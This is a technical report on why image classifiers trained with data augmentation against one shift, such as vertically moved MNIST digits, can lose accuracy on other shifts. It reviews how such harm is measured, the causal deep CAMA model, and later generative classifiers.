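# How data augmentation against one image shift can lower accuracy on another

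## Augmentation, unseen shifts and how harm is measured

Data augmentation means training an image classifier on altered copies of its images as well as the originals. It usually makes the classifier more accurate on new images with the same kind of alteration, but it can lower accuracy on images with other kinds. For example, when Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, added vertically moved digits to the training images of a convolutional network, the network became worse at recognising horizontally moved ones.

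An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers are neural networks, and a convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small filters to every part of the image. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the labels of the training images. Accuracy is the share of separate test images that the network labels correctly. A shift is any systematic change between the training images and the test images, such as added noise or poorer light. It is "seen" if the training alterations included it and "unseen" if they did not. Many papers also use "shift" for moving an image's content up, down, left or right, which this report calls translation.

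Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST holds small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten categories. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST each have a corrupted counterpart. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severities, to images held back from training. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, did the same for MNIST's digits with their own set of 15 corruptions, including translation. These sets are for testing only, because training on a corruption makes it a seen shift, which is easy to handle. Mu and Gilmer's small convolutional network recognised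 56.3% of translated digits after ordinary training and 99.1% after further training on translated digits.

### The training objective

Take $n$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights of the network, and let the loss $L(\theta;x,y)$ be a number that is small when the network gives image $x$ its correct label $y$ with high confidence. Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss small:

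$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Augmentation adds a set of transformations and a probability distribution $Q$ over them. If $g$ is one transformation, such as "move up three pixels", then $gx_i$ is the altered image. The objective becomes

$$R_{\text{aug}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\big[L(\theta;gx_i,y_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}$ is the average over transformations drawn from $Q$. So there are two averages, one over images and one over the altered versions of each image, and the label $y_i$ stays the same throughout.

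Training doesn't require computing the inner average in full. Usually, at each step, the program picks a small batch of images, applies a fresh random transformation to each one, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) explain in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that this works because, on average, the adjustments follow the slope of $R_{\text{aug}}$. A programmer can also approximate the inner average by making a fixed number of randomly transformed copies of every image beforehand.

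The assumption that an augmented image keeps its original label can fail. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) notes that certain rotations turn a 6 into a 9 and vice versa, and that large translations push the object out of the frame. Wrong labels are an obvious source of harm. Harm is more puzzling when every label is still right, as when a 4 is moved upwards.

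$R_{\text{aug}}$ has no term for a transformation that $Q$ never produces. Two sets of weights can have the same $R_{\text{aug}}$ and still differ widely in accuracy on an unseen shift, so only a test on that shift can show the difference.

### Transfer

For an augmentation $a$ and an unseen shift $b$, transfer is

$$T(a\to b)=\mathrm{Acc}_b(f_a)-\mathrm{Acc}_b(f_0)$$

Here $f_a$ is the network trained with augmentation $a$, $f_0$ is the clean baseline (the same network trained without $a$), and $\mathrm{Acc}_b$ is accuracy on test images under shift $b$. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses the same difference to evaluate any attempt to make a network more robust, and calls it relative robustness.

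Suppose someone augments with small rotations and gets the accuracies below. The numbers are invented.

| Test images | Clean baseline | Trained with rotations | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 62% | 91% | +29 | seen shift, so not transfer |
| Sheared | 70% | 78% | +8 | positive transfer |
| Blurred | 80% | 80% | 0 | no transfer |
| Fogged | 85% | 73% | −12 | negative transfer |

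Training with rotations did not help the network on blur and made it worse on fog. Both results fit the phrase "does not generalise to unseen shifts", but they need different explanations. The blur result can be explained by the network learning something specific to rotation. An explanation of the fog result has to identify something that the clean baseline had and the augmented network lost. The practical advice also differs, because an augmentation with no transfer is safe to add, while one with negative transfer lowers accuracy on another shift.

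Augmentation harms accuracy on an unseen shift when the model scores below the baseline on that shift. The model's 73% on fog is a sign of harm because the baseline scored 85%, not because the model scored 91% on rotated images. If the baseline had scored 70%, the same 73% would count as positive transfer.

Mu and Gilmer observed all three outcomes in an experiment with 31 corruptions of MNIST. They left out one corruption at a time, trained their network on the rest and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on translated digits rose from 56.3% to 87.4%. Accuracy on spatter, which covers small regions with random blotches, barely changed, from 97.76% to 97.74%. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 75.4% on stripe, which inverts the pixels in a vertical band down the middle, and from 96.0% to 85.4% on rescaled digits.

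### What can confuse the comparison

In that experiment, average accuracy over the 15 MNIST-C corruptions rose from 90.7% to 92.2%, and Mu and Gilmer describe the gain from such training as minimal. That is fair for the average, but accuracy rose 31 points on one corruption and fell 16 points on another.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a network on images with Gaussian noise, meaning small independent random changes to every pixel. Its average accuracy over the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C rose from 77.3% to 82.9%. That average hides drops from 82.3% to 57.0% under altered contrast and from 90.0% to 71.9% under fog.

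The measured benefit also depends on how the errors are averaged. Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary figure, the mean corruption error, divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of a reference network and then averages the ratios. With the clean baseline as reference, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network scores 98 against the baseline's 100, which is hardly an improvement. The baseline made few errors on fog, and the noise-trained network made nearly three times as many, which weighs heavily in a mean of ratios. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) has since reported a higher average accuracy, 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C, but even a high average can hide a loss on some corruptions.

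A fall in clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, is harder to deal with. If augmentation makes a network worse at everything, its accuracy on an unseen shift will probably fall too, for reasons that may have little to do with that shift. Yin and colleagues' table also covers adversarial training, which uses images altered by small perturbations chosen to cause errors. It lowered accuracy by 9 points on clean images, about 8 on brightened images and 17 on fogged ones. The drop on brightened images looks like the same general loss, but the drop on fogged images looks too large to be only that.

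Taori and colleagues treat clean accuracy as a confounder and propose a second measure, effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift. The function $\beta$, estimated from dozens of ordinary networks, gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. The two measures can have opposite signs. On one test, which scores the worst frame from a short stretch of video, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the ordinary trend. Yet adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training. This is negative transfer by the definition above, because $T$ counts the whole fall, whatever its source. The change in clean accuracy is also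 needed to tell how much of the fall is due to the shift.

The "clean" baseline network has rarely been trained on untouched images. Yin and colleagues trained all their networks, including the baseline, with random flips and crops, and Hendrycks and Dietterich's protocol permits both, "even though cropping overlaps with translations". A random crop puts the object in a different place each time. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, suspected that this was how networks trained on ImageNet had learned to recognise objects in new positions. With such a baseline, translation is already a seen shift for both networks, and $T$ measures only what the new augmentation adds to or takes from the effect of the crops.

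Training time can also differ. Mu and Gilmer trained their network on clean digits until it stopped improving, then switched to corrupted ones, so it had more training than the baseline. A stricter baseline would continue training on clean digits for the same number of steps. The extra steps alone seem unlikely to lower accuracy on striped digits by 16 points, but they could account for a small difference.

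Chance could do the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes retraining networks while changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently under harder tests. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence this variation requires before claiming that one model beats another. The fall on spatter above amounts to two images in ten thousand and means nothing, and a fall of a point or two from a single training run means little more.

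### Invariance and equivariance

Augmentation is usually meant to make a model invariant, so that its output stays the same when a transformation $g$ is applied to the input $x$, or $f(gx)=f(x)$. In an equivariant model, the internal representation changes in a way that corresponds to the change in the input. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) expresses this as $\Phi(gx)=g'\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ maps an image to its representation and $g'$ is the corresponding change in the representation. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ leaves the representation unchanged.

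A four-by-four image with a short vertical bar is enough to show the difference. The filter adds each pixel to the one directly below it, and the grid of sums is called a feature map.

```
image        feature map     image moved     feature map
                             2 to the right
0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0         0 0 0 0         0 0 1 0
1 0 0 0      2 0 0 0         0 0 1 0         0 0 2 0
1 0 0 0      1 0 0 0         0 0 1 0         0 0 1 0
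0 0 0 0                      0 0 0 0
```

The bar moved two columns, and so did the pattern in the feature map. The pattern moves with the image for any filter, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. If $X(q)$ is the pixel at position $q$ and $\psi$ is the filter, the feature map at position $p$ is $\sum_q X(q)\,\psi(q-p)$. Moving the image by $t$ replaces $X(q)$ with $X(q-t)$. Setting $r=q-t$ turns the sum into $\sum_r X(r)\,\psi(r-(p-t))$, which is the old feature map at $p-t$. The map has therefore moved by $t$, except near the edges, where part of the object may drop out of the frame.

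A classifier still has to turn the map into a label. Suppose its last layer gives each position its own weight, and the bar was in the left column in every training image. Training can then give the left column a weight of 1 and leave the other columns at their starting value, say 0. The original image scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for "bar" and the moved image scores 0. So the classifier is not invariant even though the convolution is equivariant.

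Global pooling, which keeps one summary of the whole map, would fix this because the largest value is 2 in both cases. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) describes equivariant layers followed by an invariant pooling step as a general blueprint for networks. Biscione and Bowers say that people overestimate how well convolutional networks cope with translation partly because they confuse equivariance with invariance. Real networks also behave less regularly than the toy example. Skipping positions between layers breaks exact equivariance, as Richard Zhang (2019) shows in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, and image borders provide information about absolute position, as *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports.

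When the toy classifier is augmented with vertical translations, the bar moves up and down but stays in the left column. The last layer's weights for the third column multiply zeros throughout training, so they never change. A bar moved to the right therefore scores 0 with or without the augmentation, which means there is no transfer. In Zhang and colleagues' network, however, accuracy on horizontal translations fell below the clean baseline. For that to happen, the vertical copies must alter weights that the network was using to recognise horizontally moved digits. Such weights exist because real digits cover several columns.

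## The moved-digit experiment and its authors' causal explanation

Zhang and colleagues first ran their experiment on a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the layer before it. The network had four hidden layers, of 512, 256, 126 and 512 units. They trained one copy on clean MNIST digits, one on clean digits plus vertically moved ones, and one on clean digits plus horizontally moved ones. They tested all three on vertically moved digits and on horizontally moved digits, over ranges from 0 to 0.9.

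Training with digits moved in one direction made the network more accurate on that direction, but its accuracy on the other direction fell below that of the clean baseline. Zhang and colleagues published these results only as curves, so there is no exact figure for the drop.

They repeated the experiment with a convolutional network based on an example program for the Keras software library. In Debian's archived copy of that program, *cifar10_cnn.py*, the network has four convolutional layers and two steps that shrink the feature maps. It then flattens the maps into one long list, which feeds a layer of 512 units. That layer therefore has separate weights for each position in the maps, as the toy bar classifier does.

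Another repeat used a wider fully connected network, with 1,024, 512, 512 and 1,024 units. In the last repeat, the added training images were whitened digits instead of moved ones. ZCA whitening subtracts the average training image from each image and multiplies the result by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels across the training set. This removes the correlations between pixels, which tends to make edges stand out.

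| Network | Added to the training images | Tested on | Accuracy against the clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | vertical translations | horizontal translations | lower |
| Fully connected | horizontal translations | vertical translations | lower |
| Wider fully connected | vertical translations | horizontal translations | lower |
| Wider fully connected | horizontal translations | vertical translations | lower |
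| Convolutional | vertical translations | horizontal translations | clearly lower |
| Convolutional | horizontal translations | vertical translations | much the same |
| Convolutional | whitened digits | vertical translations | lower |
| Convolutional | whitened digits | horizontal translations | lower |

Vertical augmentation clearly lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on horizontal translations, but horizontal augmentation barely changed its accuracy on vertical ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their appendix but do not explain it. In the caption to the same results, they write that augmentation worsens generalisation to unseen translations, without mentioning this exception.

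### What the experiment leaves out

Zhang and colleagues mention no repeated runs and show no error bars, so each curve may come from a single trained network. Accuracy fell below the baseline in several networks and with two kinds of augmentation, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The asymmetry in the convolutional network is less certain because it is based on one comparison.

They also do not state how many altered digits they added or whether every network trained for the same number of steps. They held back 5% of the training data for validation and tested the version of each network that scored best on it, but do not say whether those validation images included moved digits. The left end of each curve shows accuracy on unmoved digits, but they do not discuss whether augmentation changed it. This would help separate a general loss of accuracy from one specific to the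 unseen direction.

By default, the Keras program augments images with random translations of up to 10% in each direction and horizontal flips. If Zhang and colleagues had left this augmentation on, they would have trained their "clean" convolutional network on images with small translations. They cite the program only for its architecture, so they probably turned the augmentation off.

A more serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues give no translation range for the augmented ordinary networks, though they give one of 0.5 for the augmented version of their own model. An MNIST image is 28 pixels square, with the digit in a box about 20 pixels square near the middle. The range is probably a fraction of the image's height or width, as it is in Keras. If so, a move of 0.5 is 14 pixels, which pushes about half of a full-height digit out of the frame, and a move of 0.9 pushes out all of it.

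If the ordinary networks were trained with the same range, some of their training images may have contained only half a digit. The lower half of a 7 can look just like the lower half of a 9, so a correctly labeled image might not show enough to identify the digit. Training on such images could itself lower accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues do not rule this out.

### The causal argument

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of causal understanding. They divide the causes of an image $X$ into three parts. The label $Y$ is a cause because the digit the writer had in mind largely determines what is on the page. The variable $M$ covers whatever someone can manipulate from outside, such as rotation or translation, and $Z$ covers the remaining causes, such as handwriting style.

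This is a fair description of the moved digits, because a program moved them without regard to their labels. In photographs, the label often affects what one might manipulate. Fish, for example, usually appear in water. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) similarly divides an image into style, which augmentation changes, and content, which it leaves alone, and allows content to influence style. Zhang and colleagues accept that $Y$ may influence $M$ in the training data, but say that an outside manipulation overrides that influence.

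The next premise is that a manipulation changes $M$ but not the mechanism by which $Y$, $Z$ and $M$ together produce the image. Causal theorists call this property modularity. It holds for translation, since moving a digit does not change how people write digits. But even when the mechanism is intact, the label may not be recoverable from the image, as when a large translation pushes the digit out of the frame.

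Adversarial perturbations may also not be valid manipulations under this premise, because they depend on the label they are meant to make the classifier get wrong. Zhang and colleagues point this out, but they still test their model against such perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues' last premise is that discriminative networks, which learn only to predict a label from an image, do not represent the mechanism that produced the image and so overfit to incidental features of the training data. One of the four reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, listed this among the paper's unsupported or exaggerated statements.

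Ordinary training does not require a network to learn how images arise, but a network can cope with a manipulation without learning that. The fully connected network was still discriminative when it became accurate on horizontally moved digits after training on some. Another reviewer suggested that the failure was due as much to the network's design as to the task, since a network built to detect objects anywhere in a picture should have little trouble with moved digits.

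Another dispute is whether the argument needs causality at all. Zhang and colleagues use the notation $do(m)$, which means setting $M$ to the value $m$ rather than observing that it has that value. The difference can matter. If people tended to write sevens high on the page, then finding a digit there would be evidence that it was a seven, but moving a digit there would not.

In the model that Zhang and colleagues built, nothing influences $M$, so setting it and observing it lead to the same probabilities:

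$$p(x,y\mid do(m=0))=p(x,y\mid m=0)$$

They state this equality themselves. The meta-reviewer, who weighed four reviews of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that "one can essentially remove all causal notions" from it. That seems right about the mathematics, but the causal picture still helps in deciding which parts of a model should change when the images change, and the proposed remedy depends on that choice.

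### Whether the argument predicts harm

The clean baseline is also a discriminative network and represents the mechanism no better than the augmented network does, yet it was more accurate on the unseen direction. A failure to represent the mechanism therefore cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

Overfitting to the manipulation seen in training might explain the difference, but only if learning about vertical translation also made the network lose something it had been using to recognize horizontally moved digits. Zhang and colleagues do not identify what the network lost, and they did not examine the networks' weights or internal representations to find out.

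Limited capacity looks like an unlikely cause, at least between the two network sizes compared here. A small network might have to give up one ability to make room for another, but Zhang and colleagues saw a similar degree of overfitting in the original network, which has about 630,000 weights, and the wider one, which has about 2.1 million.

The argument also doesn't explain the asymmetry. Vertical and horizontal position are both part of $M$, and the causal explanation doesn't distinguish between them. If it predicts harm from vertical augmentation, it should also predict harm from horizontal augmentation, but horizontal augmentation caused hardly any harm in the convolutional network.

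The argument does predict that a network trained on one manipulation can remain fragile under another, which is a lack of help rather than harm. Zhang and colleagues move from one claim to the other without saying so. After describing a clear case of harm in the convolutional network, they conclude that "lack of generalization ability to unseen data is a common problem". Elsewhere they write more cautiously that training with one manipulation "might even hurt" robustness to others.

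### How deep CAMA works

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is deep CAMA, short for deep causal manipulation augmented model. It is a generative classifier. A discriminative classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of an image given a label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}$$

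To classify an image of a digit, the model computes how probable the image's pixels would be if the label were 0, then 1, and so on up to 9. When all labels are equally common, it chooses the label that makes the pixels most probable.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had already built a classifier of this kind for MNIST and found it robust to small adversarial perturbations. Zhang and colleagues added a separate variable for manipulations. Their model is

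$$p_\theta(x,y,z,m)=p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p_\theta(x\mid y,z,m)$$

Here $z$ is a list of 64 numbers for style and $m$ is a list of 32 numbers for the manipulation. The first three factors are separate because label, style and manipulation are independent in the model. The last factor is the decoder, a neural network that produces an image from all three.

The training images come with labels but not with values of $z$ and $m$. A second network, the encoder, estimates them:

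$$q(z,m\mid x,y)=q_1(z\mid x,y,m)\,q_2(m\mid x)$$

The model estimates $m$ from the image alone, so it can do this before it has the label. The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder. Computing the exact probability of an image would require integrating over every possible $z$ and $m$, so training instead raises a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability.

On clean images, training fixes $m$ at zero. The bound is then

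$$B_0(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_1}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid y,z,m=0)\,p(y)\,p(z)}{q_1(z\mid x,y,m=0)}\right]$$

The bound is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from its label and a plausible style. Because $m$ is zero for every clean digit, label and style have to account for all the variation among these digits, which leaves other values of $m$ available for alterations. If the training set also contains altered images, the encoder estimates $m$ for each of them. Training requires knowing which images are altered, but not how. Standard training does not give an ordinary network this information.

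At test time the model draws one value of $m$ from $q_2(m\mid x)$. For each label $c$ it then draws $K$ styles $z_k$ and computes a score:

$$s_c=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c,z_k,m)\,p(c)\,p(z_k)}{q_1(z_k\mid x,c,m)}$$

The model predicts the label with the highest score. If a 4 has moved upwards and $m$ captures the movement, a raised 4 should fit the pixels better than a raised 9.

A model trained only on clean digits has no experience of any $m$ other than zero, so it has not learned what a movement looks like. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on altered test images without their labels. For each image the model combines the bounds $B(x,c)$ for all ten labels, this time with $m$ estimated:

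$$B(x)=\log\sum_{c}\exp\big(B(x,c)\big)$$

Training raises $B(x)$ by changing mainly the parts of the encoder and decoder that handle $M$. The parts for the label and the style stay fixed because, under the modularity premise, a manipulation should leave them valid. The training data still includes some of the original training images.

### What deep CAMA achieved

Deep CAMA avoided negative transfer in two of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. When they trained it with horizontally moved digits, it kept its accuracy on vertically moved ones, and the same held with the directions exchanged. They also trained it on clean digits, fine-tuned it on vertical translations and tested it on horizontal ones. The curves with and without fine-tuning coincided, so fine-tuning on vertical translations neither hurt nor helped accuracy on horizontal ones.

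The model seems to have separated a digit's position from its identity to some degree. When Zhang and colleagues gave it vertically moved digits, kept its estimates of label and style, and set $m$ to zero, the decoder drew the same digits in the middle of the image.

Deep CAMA's large gains came from fine-tuning on the same kind of translation as in the test. Without fine-tuning, deep CAMA trained on clean digits was only slightly better than the ordinary network on vertical translations. Zhang and colleagues write that they do not intend to claim that generative models are more robust without fine-tuning.

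By default they fine-tuned on half of the altered test images (5,000 digits), though about 1% (100 digits) was enough for vertical translation. Even fine-tuning on this small number means that the translation is no longer an unseen shift at test time. The ordinary network was not adapted to the same images.

A reviewer raised this point about two other models with hidden variables, a conditional variational autoencoder and a deep variational information bottleneck. Their results on vertical translations were close to deep CAMA's, and the reviewer recommended fine-tuning them in the same way for a fairer comparison. The reviewer also suspected that the split between $z$ and $m$ was unnecessary. Training a version of deep CAMA without the split on one direction and testing it on the other would have helped test this.

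A simpler alternative for this problem is to augment an ordinary network's training data with shifts in both directions. A third reviewer guessed that such a network would be robust to both and wanted to see deep CAMA beat it. Zhang and colleagues object to augmentation in general because nobody can include every alteration that might occur. That is true, but fine-tuning also needs examples of each new alteration, though not their labels.

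Zhang and colleagues did not test translation on natural images. Their one experiment with photographs tested adversarial perturbations on two CIFAR-10 categories, airplanes and frogs. They used only two because generative classifiers built on variational autoencoders scored below 50% on clean CIFAR-10. Even on this easier task, deep CAMA reached 88.85% on clean images, while a discriminative convolutional network with twice as many channels reached 95.60%.

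Deep CAMA was more accurate than that network under attack, and fine-tuning usually added another 5 to 8 points. The meta-reviewer suspected that low accuracy on clean images might explain the apparent robustness. In any case, resistance to adversarial perturbations is weak evidence of robustness to other shifts. Mu and Gilmer tested four existing adversarial defences, and all of them significantly lowered accuracy on MNIST-C.

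The method also depends on having the causes right. Zhang and colleagues extended it to tables of measurements and tested this version on synthetic data with a known causal structure. It was more robust than an ordinary network when they gave it the correct structure or one with small mistakes, but its accuracy under shifts fell significantly as they put more variables in the wrong role.

### Generative classifiers since 2020

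Newer generative models have removed the obstacle that limited deep CAMA to digits and pairs of categories. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they added random noise to it, had the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest prediction error.

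Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers with discriminative ones on five benchmarks, four of images and one of online comments, where the generative classifier was a language model. They trained every model from scratch. The generative classifier was the most accurate under the shift on all five. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, its accuracy on the worst-affected group was 79.4%, against 32.2% for standard training. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, its accuracy was 90.8%, against 78.3%. The margin was much smaller on photographs of faces, where the generative classifier scored 69.4% and the best discriminative method 68.9%.

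Their explanation is more specific than the one Zhang and colleagues gave. A discriminative network can label most training images correctly from a cue such as the background. Its loss on those images then becomes very small, which leaves little training signal for learning anything about the bird. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it continues to learn.

Li and colleagues tested this idea on the comments by training one architecture in two ways. Training it to generate the comment from the label (generative training) gave 61.4% accuracy on the worst-affected group, while training it to predict the label (discriminative training) gave 35.7%. The learning signal from the majority of comments soon faded in discriminative training but not in generative training. However, accuracy on ordinary test comments was lower with generative training, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%.

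The advantage also depends on the data. Li and colleagues built an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1, and two useful cues. The reliable cue has a mean equal to the class label and standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut cue is $+b$ or $-b$, and its sign matches the class 90% of the time. Their generative classifier for this task, linear discriminant analysis, weights each independent cue by the difference between its class means divided by its within-class variance.

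With unlimited data, the shortcut then adds or subtracts about 4.4 from the score, whatever the size of $b$. When $\sigma$ is 0.15, the reliable cue contributes about 89 on average, so the shortcut hardly matters. When $\sigma$ is 0.6, the reliable cue contributes only about 5.6, and the classifier misclassifies about 37% of the cases in which the two cues disagree. In Li and colleagues' simulations with the larger $\sigma$, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data.

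It is also uncertain whether the generative objective is what makes diffusion classifiers robust. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, built a generative classifier from a visual autoregressive model, which predicts an image in steps from coarse to fine. They tested it on 100 ImageNet categories and on sketches of the same kinds of object.

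| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 45.5% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 415,056 |
| Autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% | 4,649 |

The lower two rows are both generative classifiers, but only the diffusion classifier beat the ordinary network on sketches. Chen and colleagues infer that its robustness probably comes from training on noisy images. Yet Li and colleagues' language model was also autoregressive, and it did gain under the shift. The two results involve different kinds of data and shifts, so they do not strictly conflict, but a generative objective is evidently not always enough for robustness.

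Diffusion classifiers can also depend on misleading cues. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) identified biases, including dependence on the background, in diffusion classifiers that choose among text descriptions of an image. The computation required is another obstacle. The diffusion classifier in the table needs about 100,000 times as much computation per image as the ResNet-50, and Li and colleagues call the amount such classifiers currently need impractically high.

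Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues repeated the moved-digit experiment with these newer models. They tested changes of background, hospital or artistic style, and they compared generative classifiers with discriminative ones, not an augmented classifier with the same classifier trained without augmentation. Li and colleagues also say it is unclear how to combine generative classifiers with complex augmentations such as Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. It is therefore still unknown whether a diffusion classifier trained with vertical translations would lose accuracy on horizontal ones.

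## The view that networks learn only the distortions they are shown

A simpler explanation than missing causal knowledge is that a network trained on altered images learns to handle only images like those. A network trained on vertically shifted digits would learn what raised and lowered digits look like, but not that a digit's position is irrelevant to its identity. If so, there is no reason to expect this training to help with horizontally shifted digits.

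### Learning examples and learning an invariance

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) distinguish full from partial translation invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any image and a moved copy of it. A partially invariant system does so only for images that resemble its training images.

The training objective $R_{\text{aug}}$ requires only partial invariance, because a network can bring it close to zero without satisfying $f(gx)=f(x)$ for images $x$ or transformations $g$ not used in training. A network trained on vertically moved 4s might therefore fail on vertically moved letters or horizontally moved 4s.

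Azulay and Weiss tested whether what a network learns from augmentation carries over to new images. They trained three copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The first had no augmentation. For the second, they shrank each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a black background. For the third, they enlarged each image and cropped it at random. Both augmentations change the object's position. They then shifted test images of various sizes by one pixel and recorded how often each network's answer changed.

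Each augmentation made the network's answers more stable mainly on images like those it had produced in training. Azulay and Weiss found no sign that either network had learned translation invariance in general. Part of the instability may be due to uncertainty, since a network that barely recognises very small objects will change its answer easily. But they found a similar pattern in networks trained on random crops of ImageNet photographs. Those networks were stable on typical photographs and much less stable on unusual ones.

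Learned invariance can also stop at the border between classes. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, rotated each image in a set of handwritten Japanese characters by a random angle. They removed images until the largest class had 4,828 training examples and the smallest had 5. To measure invariance they used

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid x')\big)\big]$$

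where $\hat P(\cdot\mid x)$ is the network's set of label probabilities for image $x$, and $x'$ is a rotated copy. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The networks were far less invariant to rotation on the small classes, although rotation works the same way for every character. The trend remained when all classes had the same number of original images and differed only in the number of rotated versions. Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend with changes in background brightness and stroke thickness. Their remedy is a generative model that learns such changes from the whole dataset and applies them to the small classes.

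### Networks trained on one distortion

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested whether training on one distortion helps networks handle others. They sorted 213,555 ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. For each distortion, they trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), varying the distortion's strength at random. They then tested every network on every distortion.

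They also tested people, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among the same 16 categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The table shows percent accuracy on greyscale images at one intermediate strength of each distortion.

| Trained on | Undistorted | Low contrast | Blur | High-pass | Phase noise | Rotation | Salt-and-pepper | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
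| (People) | 86.6 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 57.4 | 78.5 | – | 45.6 |
| Undistorted | 95.6 | 14.2 | 24.7 | 16.1 | 28.3 | 43.3 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Low contrast | 94.1 | 89.4 | 29.9 | 16.4 | 31.2 | 39.9 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Blur | 93.2 | 39.8 | 92.6 | 11.9 | 46.6 | 40.4 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| High-pass | 86.2 | 19.6 | 11.7 | 78.4 | 27.0 | 31.8 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Phase noise | 87.8 | 17.1 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 81.4 | 37.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
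| Rotation | 90.5 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 24.4 | 89.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 10.3 | 28.6 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 79.4 | 10.2 |
| Uniform noise | 9.8 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 80.3 |

High-pass filtering removes an image's coarse structure and leaves the fine detail. Phase noise displaces the wave patterns that make up the image. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel.

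Each specialised network beat people on its own distortion, usually by a wide margin, so the ResNet-50 architecture is evidently capable of learning any of these distortions. Yet on every distortion, people scored higher than every network in the table that had not trained on it. People had only about ten minutes of practice, but they also had a lifetime of seeing things in rain, fog and poor light.

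The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person, but the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise recognised only 10.2% of images with uniform noise. The network trained on uniform noise was at chance on salt-and-pepper noise.

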